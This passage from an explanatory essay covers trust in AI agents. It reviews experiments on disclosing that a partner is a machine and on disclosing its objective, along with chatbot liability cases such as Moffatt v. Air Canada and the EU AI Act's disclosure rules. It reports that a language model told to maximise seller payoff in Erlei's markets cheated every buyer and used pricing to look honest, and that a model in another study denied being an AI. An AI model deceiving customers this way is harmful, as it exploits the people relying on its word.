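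Users who looked only at recent games would notice a change in the agent sooner. A platform could also start a new record whenever the owner changed the model or its instructions, if it could detect the change. But an honest company would then lose its reputation with every improvement, which would give it a reason to keep an old model or hide the update.

### Disclosing that the partner is a machine

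People may also want to know whether they are dealing with a machine. Suppose that half of the players playing B are people, who keep 70 per cent of their promises, and half are machines, which keep 20 per cent. If A can't tell them apart, a promise has a 45 per cent chance of being true and A should choose Out with everyone. If A can tell, A should choose In with the people. Disclosure therefore helps trustworthy people here, and it would help trustworthy machines if the percentages were reversed.

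This assumes that people judge machines accurately. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) found that people can cooperate less with a machine when they are told it is one. In the study, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma online. About half played with another person and the rest with S++, the silent algorithm from which Crandall and colleagues later built S#. In each group, the researchers told about half of the participants the truth about their partner and misinformed the rest.

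Participants cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with the bot S++ and 41 per cent with people. They cooperated less when they thought their partner was a bot, whether or not it was. When they thought S++ was human, they cooperated with it more than with real humans. Revealing that it was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which more than cancelled this advantage. Cooperation with labelled bots matched cooperation between people only late in the game, because cooperation between people had declined by then.

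The label made no significant difference in the first round. In rounds 2 and 3, people cooperated less with a supposed bot even when it had made the same moves as a supposed human. This suggests people did not expect much worse from a bot at the start but were less willing to return its cooperation. Karpus and colleagues found the same combination in one-shot games.

S++ may then have made the problem worse. Like S#, it has an aspiration level that falls when it earns less, and a lower level makes it less likely to try for mutual cooperation again. The level fell further when participants knew S++ was a bot, so some of the later loss may have come from its reaction to their defections.

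Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tried to remove the penalty by telling 190 participants that they were playing with a bot and that, according to the data, people did better if they treated it like a human. The advice was probably sound, since people who cooperated more with the bots also tended to earn more, but the participants who received it behaved much like those told only that they were playing with a bot.

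In the 2026 Lancaster experiment, by contrast, people who knew that their partner was an AI and could chat with it cooperated at least as much as people did with each other. The difference may come from the chat or from the partner, since GPT-5.2 kept cooperating more reliably than S++. Anwar and Georgalos told all the chatbot's partners that it was an AI, so their results cannot show whether the label reduced cooperation.

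A machine cannot ask people for consent to hide what it is during an interaction, because asking would reveal that it is a machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people might instead agree in advance to a policy of not knowing, as orchestras do when musicians audition behind a screen. However, the screen hides information that should not affect the jury's decision, whereas someone deciding whether to trust a new friend with their savings has good reason to want to know if the friend is a program.

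### Disclosing the agent's objective

People cannot predict what a partner will do just from knowing that it is a machine. The agents in Wang and colleagues' study all ran on GPT-4 and nearly always promised to cooperate, so participants would have learned more from reading an agent's instructions than from its promise.

Erlei tested this kind of disclosure in markets for *credence goods*, services such as medical treatment and repairs, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Each buyer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem and did not know which it was. Solving it was worth 10 points to the buyer. An expensive treatment cost the seller 6 points and solved both kinds of problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only small ones. Four sellers each posted a price for each treatment, and a buyer could choose one of the sellers or stay out and get 1.6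 points. The chosen seller then learned what the buyer needed, treated them and charged one of the two prices.

With no further rules, a selfish seller gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. The cheap treatment solves the problem half the time, so buying is worth 5 points minus that price on average. A buyer who expects this should buy only if the price is 3 or less.

Most human sellers were more honest than that. About 30 per cent planned to cheat at least one buyer, and 66 per cent of buyers chose a seller. Erlei then replaced the sellers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, and told it to maximise the seller's payoff. The model gave every buyer the cheap treatment and charged 5, which made buying worth nothing on average. Only 44 per cent of buyers chose a seller when they knew all the sellers were language models. Those who did were on average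 1.6 points worse off than if they had stayed out. Buyers and sellers together earned 37 per cent of the points they could have earned, compared with 61 per cent with human sellers.

Prices can also carry a misleading message. In another version, buyers could see which treatment they received, and sellers had to charge the price for that treatment. A seller who makes the same profit on both treatments has no reason to give the wrong one, so equal profits suggest honesty. After reading 300 records from the human markets, the model set prices of 4 and 8, which earned it a profit of 2 on either treatment. It attracted 67 per cent of buyers, about as many as human sellers did. But it gave everyone the cheap treatment, so buying was worth 1 point on average, compared with 4 for honest treatment at those prices.

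In the next experiment, human sellers could let the model set prices and choose treatments for them, and most did. Each seller played under two conditions, one in which the model always maximised the seller's payoff and one in which sellers who used the model could choose its objective. The most popular objectives were maximising the seller's own payoff and maximising the total for buyer and seller, and a small majority chose an objective that took the buyer into account. Each buyer took part in only one condition. Buyers always knew which sellers were using the model, but only some could see its objective. The table shows the results for markets without further rules, with points averaged per person.

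| Model's objective | Could buyers see it? | Buyers who chose a seller | Buyer's points | Seller's points | Share of possible points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the seller | Yes | 80% | 2.9 | 1.5 | 74% |
| Chosen by the seller | No | 66% | 1.7 | 1.4 | 52% |
| Always selfish | Yes | 56% | 2.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| Always selfish | No | 70% | 1.2 | 1.9 | 51% |

When buyers could not see the objective a seller had chosen, many picked selfish models because they looked cheap. A selfish model charged 5 for the expensive treatment, while a model that maximised the total charged 8. Once buyers could see the objectives, the share who picked a selfish model fell from 53 to 11 per cent, and the share who picked one that maximised the total rose from 20 to 58 per cent.

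This worked because Erlei controlled the display and showed the model's real objective. Sellers earned the most from selfish models whose objective buyers could not see, so a seller who could display anything would claim to care about the total and run a selfish model. Erlei accepts that, without regulation, buyers would mostly treat such claims as cheap talk. To make the claims credible, someone would have to inspect each agent's instructions and check that the company keeps using them, but companies may want to keep them private.

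Buyers may also expect too much from a true statement of a model's objective. If a model maximises the combined total for buyer and seller, its objective doesn't depend on how they divide it. When sellers had to solve every problem, such a model overcharged buyers 92 per cent of the time.

Disclosure can also expose the agent to exploitation. Unlike buyers in these markets, a player in a prisoner's dilemma can take advantage of a generous partner. People broke most of their agreements with Wang and colleagues' cooperative agents, and a notice that these agents always cooperate would have let people exploit them safely from the first round.

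### Liability

Making sellers responsible for the result had a larger effect than disclosing their objectives. When Erlei required sellers to solve the buyer's problem, 78 per cent of buyers chose a seller, whether the sellers were people or untrained language models. Participants in both markets earned 84 per cent of the possible points. When language models also played the buyers, the rule raised the share who bought from none to all. But the rule didn't limit prices, and the model charged human buyers 8 points for every treatment. This left them with 2 points, little more than the 1.6 they would have had by staying out of the market.

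The experiment enforced this rule automatically, whereas customers outside the laboratory have to bring a claim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt brought one over a chatbot's mistake. After Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

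Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said, and that the chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, rejected both arguments. It held that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

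The tribunal found *negligent misrepresentation*, which means that the airline failed to take reasonable care over the accuracy of a statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract, but the damages were the difference between the full and reduced fares, so the result was much the same as if the chatbot's words had bound the airline. The tribunal also avoided the question of whether a chatbot can be sincere, because it needed to know only what the airline had done to prevent errors.

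Damages give an owner a reason to keep an agent honest only if enough people claim them. Suppose that a cheated A in the trust game can recover $10, the average value of a roll to A. The owner gains $4 by cheating, so cheating loses money only if more than 40 per cent of cheated users claim successfully. If only one in ten does, damages would have to exceed $40 per claim to make cheating unprofitable. Moffatt waited 15 months for a decision, and few people would wait that long to recover $10.

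An organisation can bring a case that no single customer would find worthwhile. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) describes a German consumer association's claim against a company that runs a medical practice's website, over false statements by its chatbot. The association wanted a court order to stop the false statements. The case was before the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in May 2026 and was not final in June because the Federal Court of Justice could still hear an appeal.

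### Offers that a chatbot had no authority to make

The chatbot in *Moffatt* misreported an existing policy, but companies face a different problem when a chatbot makes an offer of its own. *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024), by the American law firm McDermott Will & Emery, compares chatbots to vending machines, which can make contracts for a company without being its legal agents. On this view, a chatbot's offer binds the company if customers reasonably understand that the company has authorised the chatbot to make it.

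A Chinese court took a stricter view of what a chatbot can promise. City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000* reports that a chatbot gave a user named Liang false information, then offered to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost at first instance. The court reasoned that an AI has no legal capacity and so cannot express an intention to be bound. The Canadian tribunal also did not treat the airline's chatbot as a legal person, but concluded that the airline was therefore responsible for it. The claims differed, however, because Moffatt had relied on information about the airline's fares, while Liang wanted the court to enforce a promise.

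Two disputes from 2026 concern ordinary sales. Hughes (2026) reports in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* that a car dealer withdrew its chatbot's offer to buy back a car. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* cites a February post on a British legal advice forum about a customer who placed an order for more than £8,000 after a chatbot offered them 80 per cent off. The article argues that a business should stand behind what its chatbot says.

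If courts always followed that principle, customers could exploit companies by talking a chatbot into absurd discounts. Courts can limit this by asking what a customer could reasonably believe. Someone who has spent an hour persuading a chatbot to sell a car for £1 could hardly believe that the dealer authorised the price. Companies would still be liable for ordinary mistakes. They may respond by testing their chatbots more carefully, or by restricting what the chatbots say, which would also deprive customers of some useful and accurate answers.

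### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act regulates both manipulation by AI and disclosure of AI. Article 5 bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause them significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed other parts of the Act, did not change that date. A chatbot that tricks someone out of $5 manipulates them by Simon's definition, but the harm is probably too small for the ban. The ban would much more clearly cover a romance scam that takes someone's savings.

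Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one, unless this is obvious. It has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply with a separate duty to mark AI-generated content, but that extension did not cover Article 50(1). Enforcement may take longer. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) noted in July that most member states were not on track to set up the responsible authorities by the August deadline.

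Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50(1), the notice must come no later than the first interaction, and a line in the terms and conditions is not enough. The system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks, so a commercial chatbot would not be allowed to deny being one, as the model in Gressel and colleagues' experiment did. Systems that researchers develop and use only for scientific research are exempt. The duty also doesn't cover messages that an AI drafts and a person properly reviews and sends, so a customer may still receive a promise that the sender did not word.

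The guidelines add that an AI agent dealing with people, for example to negotiate a contract, must disclose whom it is acting for. A reputation can then attach to something more lasting than the agent's name, and a cheated customer knows whom to sue. But Article 50(1) does not require the agent to disclose its objective, the information that helped buyers in Erlei's markets.

The European Commission also suggests that agents prove their identity where feasible, for example with digital wallets that hold electronic certificates of an agent's identity and authority. If a certificate stated the largest discount a shop's chatbot could offer, a customer could check an offer of 80 per cent off before ordering.
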